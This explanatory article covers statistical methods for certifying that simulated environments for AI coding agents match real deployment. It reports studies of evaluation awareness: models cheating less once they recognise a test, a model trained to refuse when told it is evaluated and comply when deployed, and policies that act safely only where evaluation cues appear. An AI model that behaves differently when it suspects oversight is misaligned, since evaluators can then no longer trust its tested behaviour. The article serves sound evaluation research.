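# Statistical tests for certifying that a simulated environment is indistinguishable from its target

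## Why simulated environments are checked against real data

Developers run an AI agent in a simulated environment to learn how it will behave in a target environment, the real setting that the simulation has to reproduce. The target is usually live deployment, with real users and real files. Results from the simulation carry over to the target only as far as the two resemble each other, so evaluators compare the simulation with data from the target, which they can do with statistical tests. Ideally, the two would be indistinguishable, meaning that no method of examining the data could tell simulated from real better than guessing. No finite amount of data can establish this, so the practical aim is a certificate, which is an upper bound on a stated distance between the two environments that holds with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions.

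### A coding agent at work

A coding agent is a language model connected to a file system and a command line. When a programmer asks it to repair a failing test, it opens the relevant file, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the output and tries again if any still fail. OpenAI (2025) released an agent of this kind, Codex, which reads and edits files and runs commands inside a container (a sealed-off computing environment) that holds the user's code.

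*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how a model uses tools. A program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model outputs either a final message or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a directory. If it outputs a tool call, the program runs it, appends the result (the tool response) to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a final message, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

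A step is one action by the agent and the environment's response to it. A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps in one run, and a prefix is the part of a trajectory up to a given step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action given the prefix. A language model's policy involves chance, so the same prefix can lead to different actions on different runs. The environment also follows a rule, responding based on the prefix and the latest action. This rule involves chance too, because a server may time out or a colleague may have changed a file in the meantime. The agent's policy and the environment's rule together produce the trajectory, so a change in either one changes the trajectories.

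For the coding agent, the target environment consists of programmers' actual repositories, including half-finished changes, and the network services that their commands reach. Testing a new agent directly in that environment is hard to justify. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an unreleased model running on live systems could leak data or do damage during the evaluation, but rebuilding the exact state of every outside system may be infeasible. OpenAI instead took recorded sessions, kept a prefix from each, let the new model continue from there, and had another language model write the tool responses. This work drew on roughly 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' use of Codex. Such recordings are reference data, meaning steps or trajectories from the target environment against which evaluators check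 the simulation. A simulated environment built to reproduce one particular recorded situation is called a matched environment.

Sometimes the simulation has to include the user as well. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a test set-up for customer-service agents in which a language model plays the customer, writing in informal Brazilian Portuguese. The agent's tool calls return synthetic results, so no call reaches the company's production systems. The evaluators therefore have to make both the customer's messages and the tool results realistic.

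### What a mismatch does to the result

A wrong tool response can distort a test even if the agent suspects nothing. Suppose the simulated server refuses a connection that the real server would accept. If the agent then finds a way around the refusal, the evaluator records a breach of restrictions that would not have happened in real use. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and simulate tools that always work the first time. Such a simulation leaves out the situations in which agents tend to go wrong. Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool failures "often induce misalignment". This was one reason they showed the tool simulator the original session, so that it could reproduce the outages that had occurred.

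The agent may also notice signs that it is in a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that someone is testing it. A model can have the ability without the tendency, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures only whether a model can distinguish a test from deployment when asked, not whether it considers the question unprompted and acts on the answer. OpenAI's post on how it measures alignment lists cues that reveal a test, including inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Replaying real conversations removes many of these cues, although an unconvincing tool response can reintroduce them. One OpenAI model classified about 5% of real conversations as tests, compared with nearly all of the traditional tests.

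Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved on a test of whether agents respect warnings with how the same models behaved in comparable real Codex sessions. All six did worse on the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that the test measured respect for warnings, but in only 22.8% where they thought it measured resistance to malicious planted instructions. This may be because an agent that mistakes a warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real cases only approximately, so part of the gap between test and real behaviour may come from differences in the cases rather than from the models' awareness of being tested.

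A smaller experiment avoids that difficulty by changing only one line of the task. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, and the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When a sentence at the top of the prompt announced a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one environment, picked because the effect looked most telling there, and peralice calls it tentative.

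*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are under test, though what a model says may not reliably show what it has detected. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal activations of six open-weight models separated test prompts from ordinary ones, while at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The two measures were barely correlated across prompts. The safest reading is probably that the effect of test awareness varies with the model and with what it believes the test is for, and an evaluator seldom knows either in advance. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier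 model because the model voiced its awareness so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

### Experts and shuffled reports

People who build simulations had to ask whether their models resembled real systems long before language models existed. They call this validation, which means establishing that a model represents a system well enough for its purpose. A bibliography that Osman Balci and Robert Sargent compiled in 1980 already listed 125 publications on the subject. The usual method was to compare the model's output with records of the real system, either informally or statistically. In a tutorial on validation techniques, Sargent notes that modellers can apply most of them either way, and that no procedure exists for choosing among them.

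In 1980 the operations researcher Lee Schruben proposed testing a simulation by counting how often experts can tell its output from real data. The modeller prints the simulation's output in exactly the format of the real system's reports, shuffles the two kinds together, and asks people who know the system well to pick out the simulated ones. If they can, the modeller asks how they did it and uses their answers to improve the model. If they cannot, the modeller has found no evidence of a fault, at least not one that these experts could see in this kind of report.

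The idea comes from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Kenneth Colby and colleagues borrowed it before Schruben did. In 1972 they ran what they called Turing-like indistinguishability tests on a program that simulated a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview. The method is still in use. In *A Turing Test for Crowds*, Webster and Amos (2019) asked 384 student volunteers to compare real crowds with simulated ones, and found that people without special training could reliably tell the two apart. They separately tested whether the volunteers could say which crowd was real. This was sensible, because a judge who separates the real clips from the simulated ones but mislabels both groups has still found a difference.

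### The statistics in one small case

To apply Schruben's procedure to the coding agent, an evaluator might prepare 20 pairs of tool responses. In each pair, both responses follow the same prefix and command, but one comes from a real session and the other from the simulator. An experienced programmer then picks the response in each pair that she thinks is simulated.

The real environment returns each possible response with some probability, and together these probabilities form a distribution. The simulator has its own distribution. Nobody can observe either directly, so the evaluator has only a sample from each, here 20 responses. All the uncertainty in what follows comes from judging distributions by samples.

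The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test may reject, is that the programmer is guessing, with an even chance on each pair. A guesser will get about 10 right but sometimes more, so the evaluator decides beforehand to report a difference only if the programmer gets 15 or more. A guesser gets 15 or more right about 2.1% of the time, which is the test's false alarm rate, the probability of reporting a difference when none exists.

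Power is the probability that the test detects a difference when there is one, and it depends on the size of the difference. If the programmer's true rate of spotting the simulated response is 80%, she has about an 80% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 pairs right. If her true rate is 60%, that chance is only about 13%, so the evaluator will usually miss the difference. With 200 pairs and a threshold of 115, the false alarm rate is still about 2%, but the power against a true rate of 60% rises to nearly 80%.

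Now suppose she gets 12 of the 20 right, which is not significantly better than guessing. From this score, the evaluator can compute an upper 95% confidence bound, which is a limit on her unknown true rate calculated by a method that gives a value at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions. For 12 out of 20, the bound is 78%. If her true rate were any higher, she would score 12 or lower less than one time in twenty. The result is therefore consistent with a programmer who is guessing and with one who is right more than three times out of four.

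These numbers assume that the pairs are independent. Twenty pairs cut from one session are not, because a single simulator error, such as a wrong folder name, could give away all of them. The test as described also flags only high scores, so it would miss a programmer who got 2 out of 20 right. A guesser does that badly only about twice in 10,000 tries, so she can see a difference but is reading it backwards. Taylor, Louis and Mocko (2025) make the same point in *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation*, where they note that a model that predicts only 20% of coin tosses correctly is more informative than one that gets 50%, because a user can bet against it.

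### What a check has to settle

Before this arithmetic can mean much, the evaluator has to decide what to compare, which detectors to include, and how large a difference to tolerate. A detector is any rule, classifier or model that labels data "simulated" or "real", as the programmer did.

Comparing single tool responses will expose bad formatting or implausible error messages, but it will miss a simulator that lists a file the agent deleted forty steps earlier, since each response looks fine on its own. Comparing longer prefixes or whole trajectories can reveal that kind of fault. The choice of policy also matters, because the reference data usually come from an older model. If a new model runs in the simulation, its trajectories will differ from the recorded ones even in a perfect copy of the target. Williams and colleagues dealt with this by also running the old model in the simulation,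 on its own recorded prefixes, so that any remaining difference had to come from the environment. Fidelity also depends on the range of situations, which Taylor and colleagues illustrate with the approximation of sin *x* by *x*. Its fidelity is undefined until someone specifies a range of angles, since the approximation is within 1% up to about 14 degrees but about 11% off at 45 degrees. Similarly, a simulated repository may be faithful for small Python projects and poor for projects that use a database.

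Detectors such as an experienced programmer, a formula that compares the lengths of error messages, and a language model that reads entire transcripts will detect different signs that an environment is simulated. The agent under test is also a detector, and the most important one for evaluation awareness. Agents also keep improving, and OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. An evaluator who wants a guarantee that holds against future detectors has to bound the advantage of every possible detector (roughly, how much better than chance it can do).

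The tolerance is the largest distance that the evaluator will accept, and it cannot be derived from a theorem. Taylor and colleagues treat the 1% in their example as a subjective choice. The right tolerance depends on what the test is for. An error of five percentage points does little harm when the test is meant to show whether a coding agent completes half of its tasks or three quarters of them. But the same error is fifty times the rate of interest when the question is whether the agent deletes files without permission once in a thousand sessions. The evaluator should fix the tolerance before the check, because afterwards they can always find one that the simulation meets.

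## Total variation distance and the best possible detector

The total variation distance between the distributions of simulated and real data equals the advantage of the best possible detector, so it bounds the advantage of every detector, including those nobody has built yet.

### Advantage and distance

For a given prefix and command, let P be the distribution of the simulator's responses and Q the distribution of the real environment's responses. A detector's advantage is the probability that it labels a response from P "simulated" minus the probability that it labels a response from Q "simulated". The advantage is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for a coin flip, and negative for a detector that labels real responses "simulated" more often than simulated ones.

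Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under P and Q. An event is any set of outcomes, such as all responses that contain an error message. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no outcome can come from both.

Suppose the coding agent runs a project's tests, and only three responses are possible. Take these made-up probabilities:

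| Response | Simulated (P) | Real (Q) | P − Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| A test fails | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Command times out | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.08 |

Three outcomes make eight events. The event with no outcomes and the event with all three have the same probability in both environments. For single outcomes, the differences are 0.10 (pass), 0.02 (fail) and 0.08 (time out). For pairs, they are 0.08 (pass or fail), 0.02 (pass or time out) and 0.10 (fail or time out). The largest difference is 0.10, so TV is 0.10. A detector that labels every passing run "simulated" and every other run "real" labels 80% of simulated runs and 70% of real runs "simulated", so its advantage is also 0.10.

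Timeouts here are five times as common in the real environment as in the simulation, but TV is small because it measures absolute differences in probability rather than ratios. A simulator can therefore omit a rare event with little increase in TV.

### Why no detector can do better

Let d(x) be the probability that a detector labels outcome x "simulated". This probability is 0 or 1 for a fixed rule, but can take any value from 0 to 1 for a detector that involves chance, such as a language model. The detector's advantage is the sum of d(x) × (P(x) − Q(x)) over all outcomes x.

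Where P(x) is greater than Q(x), the term for x is largest when d(x) is 1. Everywhere else the term is negative or zero, so it is largest when d(x) is 0. The best detector therefore labels an outcome "simulated" exactly when the simulator is more likely than the real environment to produce it. If S is the set of those outcomes, the best detector's advantage is P(S) − Q(S).

The largest advantage, P(S) − Q(S), is a difference in the probability of one event, so it cannot exceed TV. It is also at least TV, because any event E corresponds to a detector that labels the outcomes in E "simulated", and that detector's advantage, P(E) − Q(E), is at most P(S) − Q(S). If Q gives E the higher probability, the same argument works for the outcomes outside E. The largest advantage therefore equals TV.

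Since P and Q each add up to 1, the amount by which P exceeds Q on S equals the amount by which Q exceeds P elsewhere. TV is therefore half the sum of all the absolute differences, which in the example is ½ × (0.10 + 0.02 + 0.08) = 0.10.

Karpman (2023), in *A short introduction to provable security in symmetric cryptography*, gives essentially this proof and observes that it is constructive, since it specifies the best detector. But running that detector requires complete knowledge of both distributions, so an evaluator who has only samples must use worse ones.

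If a fair coin decides whether the detector receives a simulated or a real response, its chance of being right is ½ plus half its advantage. The best possible accuracy is therefore (1 + TV)/2, or 55% in the example. This formula assumes even odds. If nine responses in ten were real, a detector could reach 90% accuracy by labelling everything "real", with an advantage of zero.

*Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) uses this identity to measure how much a shopping agent reveals about its user. He, Hou and colleagues built pairs of worlds that differ only in private facts, such as whether the user's pension fund has collapsed, and asked an observer to infer the world from what the merchant sees. With the language model Qwen3-32B as the observer and the smaller Qwen3-8B as the agent, the advantage was 0.56, which corresponds to 78% accuracy. They also had a judge flag sessions in which the agent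 disclosed a private fact. In the sessions it did not flag, the observer still had an advantage of 0.23 to 0.29, depending on the agent's instructions, because the agent had rephrased private facts in vaguer terms, such as "going through a personal transition". A judge of simulated tool responses who looks only for familiar giveaways could miss a difference in the same way.

Any detector's true advantage is a lower bound on TV. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024) use this to audit synthetic data with classifiers in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*. A poor score from one classifier does not put an upper limit on TV, because a better classifier may exist.

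### Two draws that agree as often as possible

TV can also be interpreted without a detector, using couplings. A coupling is a way of drawing a simulated response and a real response together that preserves each one's distribution. TV is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two responses differ. *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* (2026) states this result, the coupling lemma, in a review of standard facts about TV.

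In the example, the best coupling gives both environments the same outcome with the smaller of that outcome's two probabilities: 0.70 for passing, 0.18 for failing and 0.02 for timing out. These add up to 0.90. With the remaining probability of 0.10, the simulated tests pass while the real run either fails (0.02) or times out (0.08). The simulated tests then pass with probability 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80, as they should, and the other totals are also correct. The two responses differ exactly 10% of the time.

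No coupling can make the simulated and real responses differ with probability less than TV. The simulated response is more likely than the real one to fall in S, by P(S) − Q(S) = TV. So under any coupling, the probability that the simulated response is in S and the real one is not must be at least TV.

Independent draws are a much worse coupling. In the example they differ about 40% of the time, though TV is only 0.10. An evaluator who counts how often each simulated response differs from the recorded one will therefore overstate the distance, often by a lot.

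Couplings are useful because each one gives an upper bound on TV, whereas a detector gives a lower bound. If an engineer can show that a simulator returns exactly what the real system would have returned in at least 97% of cases, then TV is at most 0.03, however bad the other responses are.

### What this implies for the agent's behaviour

For evaluation, we can treat the agent itself as a detector. Let x be everything the agent sees before it acts, and let b(x) be the probability that its policy then produces some behaviour, such as deleting a file without permission. Like d(x), b(x) is always between 0 and 1, so the proof above applies unchanged. If the TV between the distributions of x in the simulated and target environments is at most e, the probability of the behaviour differs between the two environments by at most e.

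This holds for every behaviour at once, including those the evaluator never thought to measure, and whether or not the agent reasons about being in a test. If e is 0.03 and the agent deletes files in 2% of simulated runs, it does so in at most 5% of real ones. But if it never deletes files in simulation, the real rate could still be 3%, which may be far too high.

The policy must be the same in both settings, with the same model weights, sampling settings and rules for dropping old text from the prompt. "What the agent sees" must cover everything that can affect its output, including the list of available tools and, if the agent can measure them, response times.

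TV also depends on how finely outcomes are described. The three-outcome example lumps all failing runs together, but real test output contains file names, line numbers and timings. If every simulated response but no real one ended with an odd invisible character, TV between the full texts would be 1, while TV between the three categories would still be 0.10. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares evaluation tasks with deployment tasks and gives a condition under which categories are enough. If an agent's expected score varies by at most z among tasks in the same category, its average score in the two settings differs by at most z plus the TV between the category frequencies. An evaluator who relies on categories therefore needs a reason to think the agent treats members of the same category alike.

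The agent also influences what it sees, because it picks the commands. Karpman gives a small example in which a hidden function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three inputs. In one world all eight such functions are equally likely, and in the other only 001, 011, 110 and 111 are possible, again with equal probability. If the agent chooses two inputs to query in advance, the TV between the answers in the two worlds is 1/4. If it instead queries the first input, then the third after a 0 or the second after a 1, the TV rises to 1/2, because the second answer is always 1 in the restricted world but only half the time in the unrestricted one.

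Similarly, a comparison that uses a fixed list of commands can understate the TV distance for a coding agent that reads each output before choosing its next command. The evaluator has to compare the environments under the agent's own policy, over as many steps as the behaviour takes, and the distance can grow with every step.

### Bounds based on leaked information

Two papers by Igor Santos-Grueiro express the bound on behaviour in terms of information. One of them, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), uses the term "regime leakage" for cues that let an agent distinguish evaluation from deployment. It measures leakage by the mutual information I between the agent's observations and its setting, which is the average amount by which the observations reduce uncertainty about the setting. I is 0 if the observations reveal nothing about the setting, and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm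 of 2) if they identify it with certainty and the two settings are equally likely. The paper's theorem uses a loss between 0 and B that scores how bad an action is. It shows that the agent's expected loss differs between the two settings by at most B × √(2I).

The derivation uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) when x is drawn from P. The setting affects the agent's action only through what the agent sees, so the action carries at most I of information about the setting. When the two settings are equally likely, this information equals the average KL divergence of the two action distributions from their equal mixture. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2). Applying this to both terms of the average gives a TV of at most √(2I) between the agent's actions in the two settings.

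Bounding TV through the information I is less precise than computing TV directly. In the three-outcome example, I is about 0.0165, which gives a bound of 0.18, although TV is 0.10. To guarantee with this bound that no behaviour's probability shifts by more than five percentage points, an evaluator would have to show that I is at most 0.00125.

The assumption of even odds is easy to violate. Suppose that only 1% of an agent's sessions are tests, and that the agent recognises every one of them. TV is 1, but I is only about 0.056 because there was little uncertainty to remove, so the formula gives an incorrect upper bound on TV of 0.33. Santos-Grueiro states the assumption in an appendix and notes there that other odds change the constant, but omits it from the theorem. An evaluator should compute I as if tests and real sessions were equally common, whatever their actual frequencies.

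There is a more serious problem with the loss. The theorem allows it to depend on the setting as well as on the action, and in that case the bound can fail even if nothing leaks. Deleting a folder might cost nothing in a disposable container and a great deal in a real repository. An agent that deletes it in both places behaves identically and still has the largest possible difference in loss. The bound is correct when one loss function scores both settings. (The appendix arrives at twice the stated bound and attributes the factor of two to convention. For a single loss between 0 and B, the smaller figure is the right one.)

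I is also very hard to compute for long histories. Santos-Grueiro instead trained models to hide the setting from a small neural network that read their internal activations. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the setting was whether the prompt described the user as a scientist or as a flat-earther. As the training pressure increased, the network's accuracy fell to about chance, but the model kept telling the flat-earther that the Earth is flat until the pressure was roughly twice that level. The network is again only one detector, so its failure to find a cue doesn't rule out a better detector finding one.

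The other paper, *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), is about what an evaluator can learn about the agent. It calls two hypotheses about an agent's alignment normatively indistinguishable if they lead to the same distribution of observable behaviour under evaluation. It repeats the √(2I) bound on TV, this time with the even odds stated explicitly. Its main theorem is that if two policies coincide on everything the evaluation can reach and diverge elsewhere, the evaluation cannot distinguish them. This follows almost directly from the assumption, so the interesting question is whether such policies arise in practice. The paper constructs two examples.

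In one, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid that contains deadly lava. Guardrails appear in every evaluation layout but only half the time in deployment. One policy takes a safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. Over 100,000 episodes per setting, it failed in 0.008% of evaluation episodes and 48.381% of deployment episodes. A policy that always avoids lava failed in 0.009% of evaluation episodes, so the evaluation could not separate the two. If the guardrails are either all present or all absent and nothing else differs, TV between what the agent sees in the two settings is 0.5, and the behaviour bound limits the rise in its failure rate to 50 percentage points. The actual rise was 48.4 points, close to that worst case. The information bound is looser, at about 66 points.

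The other example is a version of the language model Llama-3.2-3B that Santos-Grueiro trained to output "refuse" when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and "comply" when told that it was deployed. It did so on every new prompt when the instructions were worded as in training. With paraphrased instructions, it output "refuse" in 458 of 1,440 evaluation cases and 501 of 1,440 deployment cases, a difference of three percentage points. The instructions still differed between the two settings, so a detector that knew them could have told the settings apart. The bound limits how far behaviour can shift, and an agent may well ignore a difference it could in principle exploit.

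### Converting AUC and pair accuracy

Evaluators often report a detector's AUC instead of its advantage. Many detectors output a score, and the evaluator picks a threshold above which an item counts as simulated. Each threshold has a true positive rate, the share of simulated items that score above it, and a false positive rate, the share of real items that score above it. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for all thresholds, and AUC is the area under it.

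AUC is also the probability that a random simulated item scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting half. It therefore equals the accuracy of an observer who sees one item of each kind and picks the higher-scoring one as simulated. *Task-Based Optimization of Computed Tomography Imaging Systems* (2015) explains this for observers who look for a signal in medical images. The programmer who judged 20 pairs of tool responses took this kind of test.

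If TV is e, the true positive rate at any threshold is at most the false positive rate plus e, and never more than 1. The area under this upper bound is ½ + e − e²/2, the highest possible AUC. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, credit this formula to Sadasivan and colleagues, who concluded from it that nobody can reliably detect AI-generated text once TV is small. Chakraborty and colleagues reply that this applies to a single text, and that a detector with many texts from the same source can do much better.

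They also write that a detector based on the likelihood ratio P(x)/Q(x) always attains the AUC bound, which is too strong. The likelihood ratio attains the maximum advantage at one threshold, but the AUC bound is reached only if the ROC curve meets its upper limit at every false positive rate. In the three-outcome example, ranking responses by likelihood ratio gives an AUC of 0.557, below the bound of 0.595. No other scoring rule has a higher AUC than the likelihood ratio, a result that *Feature Cross Search via Submodular Optimization* (2021) calls folklore. A judge who compares the two items of a pair directly cannot do better either, because the best guess is always that the item with the higher likelihood ratio is the simulated one.

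Solving the formula for e turns an observed AUC into a lower bound on TV. An AUC of A implies a TV of at least 1 − √(2 − 2A). The same number means something different as an accuracy on single items at even odds, where the lower bound is 2A − 1:

| Score | TV is at least (accuracy on single items) | TV is at least (AUC or accuracy on pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.051 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.106 |
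| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.293 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.553 |

These figures treat the score as the detector's true rate, and a score from a finite sample needs a margin for error on top.

A detector's AUC can be 0.5 even when the simulated and real data differ greatly. Suppose every simulated error message is 200 to 300 characters long, while half of the real ones are shorter than 200 characters and half are longer than 300. If the detector's score is the length of the message, its AUC is exactly 0.5. But a threshold at 200 characters has an advantage of 0.5, and a rule that labels everything between 200 and 300 characters "simulated" has an advantage of 1. The largest gap between the true and false positive rates is therefore worth reporting along with the AUC. *PolyGraph Discrepancy* (2025) describes a method for scoring computer-generated graphs, and one variant of the method uses the threshold with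 the largest gap on the data used to fit the classifier.

### Other distances, and what they would miss

KL divergence depends on ratios of probabilities, and it changes when P and Q are swapped. Suppose the real system reports a full disk once in 10,000 commands, and the simulator never does but is otherwise perfect. TV is 0.0001. The average log ratio over real data is infinite, because the simulator gives a real outcome zero probability. Over simulated data the average is only about 0.0001, so an evaluator who computed KL that way would hardly notice the omission. By Pinsker's inequality, a small KL in either direction guarantees a small TV, but a large KL does not imply a large TV.

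KL is convenient in training because it is an average of log ratios, which a program can estimate one session at a time. He et al. had a language model estimate the log ratio for each session and penalised the shopping agent for it. On tasks that required the agent to talk to the store's assistant, the penalty cut Qwen3-32B's advantage from 0.809 to 0.031. This is good evidence that the agent leaks less, but any detector's advantage, including this 0.031, is only a lower bound on TV.

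Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between the average scores of simulated and real data under any scoring function in a restricted family, which the evaluator determines by choosing a measure of similarity called a kernel. An evaluator might apply MMD to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If the simulator always gets one folder name wrong, the embeddings hardly change and MMD stays close to zero. But TV between the full responses is 1, and an agent that notices the folder name could behave differently in every run.

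Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance between coupled draws from the two distributions, using a distance measure the evaluator picks. TV is the special case in which any two different responses are at distance 1. If the measure is the number of edited characters, changing an exit code from 0 to 1 is a tiny difference, although it reverses the meaning of the response and probably changes the agent's next action. Conversely, one enormous log file in a thousand responses can account for most of the Wasserstein distance but changes TV by at most 0.001. A small MMD or Wasserstein distance guarantees a small change in behaviour only if the agent responds to similar inputs in similar ways, and a single character can change what a coding agent does.

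TV can also be too strict, because it counts differences that no feasible computation could find. Cryptographers use a weaker notion, computational indistinguishability, which covers only efficient detectors. Reyzin (2019), in *Lecture notes on Indistinguishability*, requires that no detector running for at most time t have an advantage greater than ε. Suppose the real system creates 1,000-bit access keys from true randomness, while the simulator stretches a random 128-bit seed into 1,000 bits with a good cryptographic generator. The simulator can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible keys, so TV is almost exactly 1. To exploit this, a detector would in effect have to search through the seeds, which no agent could do during a test.

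The bound on behaviour also holds for this weaker notion. Reyzin proves that after the data are processed for time s, no detector that runs for at most t − s has an advantage above ε. So if the agent's computation and the check for the behaviour together fit within t, the probability of the behaviour differs by at most ε between the simulation and the target. Cryptographers obtain such guarantees by assuming that certain problems are hard to compute. It is difficult to see what assumption could give a similar guarantee for a language model that writes tool responses. The failure of today's detectors does not give one, because a better detector could need no more computation than they do.

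## From single steps to whole trajectories

A coding agent may issue hundreds of commands for one request, so a simulator with a small error in each response can produce runs that differ greatly from real ones. An evaluator can use the single-step errors to bound this difference, provided they are measured in the situations the agent encounters.

### Two kinds of check

In a per-step check, the evaluator takes a prefix and an action and compares the simulator's next response with the real environment's. In a trajectory-level check, the evaluator runs the same agent in both environments and compares the complete trajectories.

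A per-step check has to account for the whole prefix. Suppose the coding agent writes a file called notes.txt at step 3 and prints it at step 40, and the simulator answers every command with a random recorded response to the same command. At step 40 the simulator may report that notes.txt does not exist, or print text that the agent never wrote. The real file contains what the agent wrote, so given the prefix, the distance between the real and simulated response distributions at that step is close to 1. An evaluator who pools all the steps and looks only at pairs of command and response will miss this, because for each command the simulated responses have exactly the recorded distribution. A judge who sees only the last few steps will miss it too.

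As Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, a command that deletes a file may print nothing informative, so the simulator has to infer the change when it happens and keep a record of it. They built a simulator, Trace2Env, in which a language model maintains an explicit record of the environment's state and uses knowledge extracted from earlier runs. They compared it with a language model given only a description of the environment and the history so far.

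In the per-step check, both simulators received real prefixes and another model scored the next response. With the same underlying model, the prompted simulator averaged 69.5 out of 100 over seven environments, and Trace2Env averaged 75.9. The whole-run check used other environments, including ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. An agent played inside the simulator, and its actions were then replayed in the real game. With the prompted simulator, the agent succeeded in 97% of the simulated tasks but only 3% of the replays. With Trace2Env, it succeeded in 88% of the simulated tasks and 85% of the replays. In one run with the prompted simulator, the agent issued an invalid command to put an object down, the simulator reported success, and everything afterwards was consistent with that false report.

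The agent succeeded 93% of the time when it played the real game. An evaluator who compared only success rates would have preferred the prompted simulator, because its 97% was closer to that figure than Trace2Env's 88%. The replays are a harsh test, though, because a fixed list of actions cannot adapt to the real game's responses. An agent that saw the real error message might have corrected its command. The 3% therefore shows how few of the simulated successes were possible in the real game, not how well the agent would have played it.

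### How step errors add up

If the TV between the simulated and the real next response is at most e for every prefix and action, then the TV between whole trajectories of T steps is at most 1 − (1 − e)^T. To prove this, we run the two environments side by side from the same starting point. As long as the two histories agree, the agent sees the same thing in both environments, so we can let it take the same action. We then draw the two responses from the best coupling, under which they differ with probability at most e. The histories therefore still agree after T steps with probability at least (1 − e)^T. Under any coupling, the probability that the trajectories differ is an upper bound on their TV, which gives the result.

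For small e this is a little less than T × e. With e = 0.001 and T = 200, it is about 0.18. If the agent deletes files without permission in 2% of simulated runs, the real rate could then be as high as 20%, even though the error at each step is at most a tenth of a percentage point. To guarantee a TV of 0.05 over 200 steps, e must be at most about 0.00026, or one response in 3,900.

What happens after the histories diverge doesn't affect this calculation, because the coupling already counts those runs as different. The bound is therefore the same whether a simulator makes one false report and then recovers or bases many later reports on the false one. The ALFWorld runs suggest that these two kinds of error can have very different effects on the agent's behaviour.

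### Giveaways and small biases

The bound is exact, for example, for a simulator that copies the real environment perfectly except that each response has a probability e of containing a string that no real response ever contains, such as the name of the simulation software. A detector that searches the transcript for the string never flags a real run and flags every simulated run that contains it. Its advantage is 1 − (1 − e)^T, and so is the TV. The same is true when the simulator leaves out an event that occurs in the real environment. If real commands time out once in a thousand and simulated ones never do, 18% of real 200-step runs contain something that the agent never encounters in the test.

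Other errors accumulate far more slowly. Suppose each response contains one random bit, which is 1 with probability 0.5 in the real environment and 0.501 in the simulation. The TV at each step is again 0.001, but no single bit identifies the simulation, so a detector can only count the ones and look for a slight excess. Over 200 steps the simulation produces 0.2 more ones on average, while the count typically varies by about 7 by chance.

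KL divergence captures this because the KL between whole trajectories is the sum of the average KLs at each step. The probability of a trajectory is a product of step probabilities, so its log ratio is a sum, and the agent's action probabilities cancel. For the biased bit, the KL per step is about 2e², or 0.000002, which adds up to 0.0004 over 200 steps. By Pinsker's inequality, the TV is then at most √(0.0004/2), or about 0.014. This bound grows with the square root of T, so it would reach 0.18 only after more than 32,000 steps, while the giveaway string reaches that TV in 200.

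| Steps | TV with giveaway string (e = 0.001) | TV with biased bit (e = 0.001) | Largest e that guarantees a TV of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.0025 | 0.0051 |
| 50 | 0.049 | 0.0056 | 0.0010 |
| 200 | 0.181 | 0.011 | 0.00026 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.025 | 0.000051 |

An evaluator who knows only that each step is within e has to assume the worse case. To claim the slower growth, they need to bound the KL at each step, which means ruling out responses that are much more likely in one environment than in the other. For the giveaway string, KL is infinite in one direction, and in the other Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.32, which is weaker than the 0.18 from the coupling.

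Many simulators are language models, which developers train on this kind of step error. A language model outputs text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and training lowers its average log loss on the next token. The excess of this loss over its lowest possible value is the KL per token. But even a small excess adds up. At 0.01 per token, a response of 500 tokens has a KL of 5, and Pinsker's inequality then does not rule out any TV up to 1.

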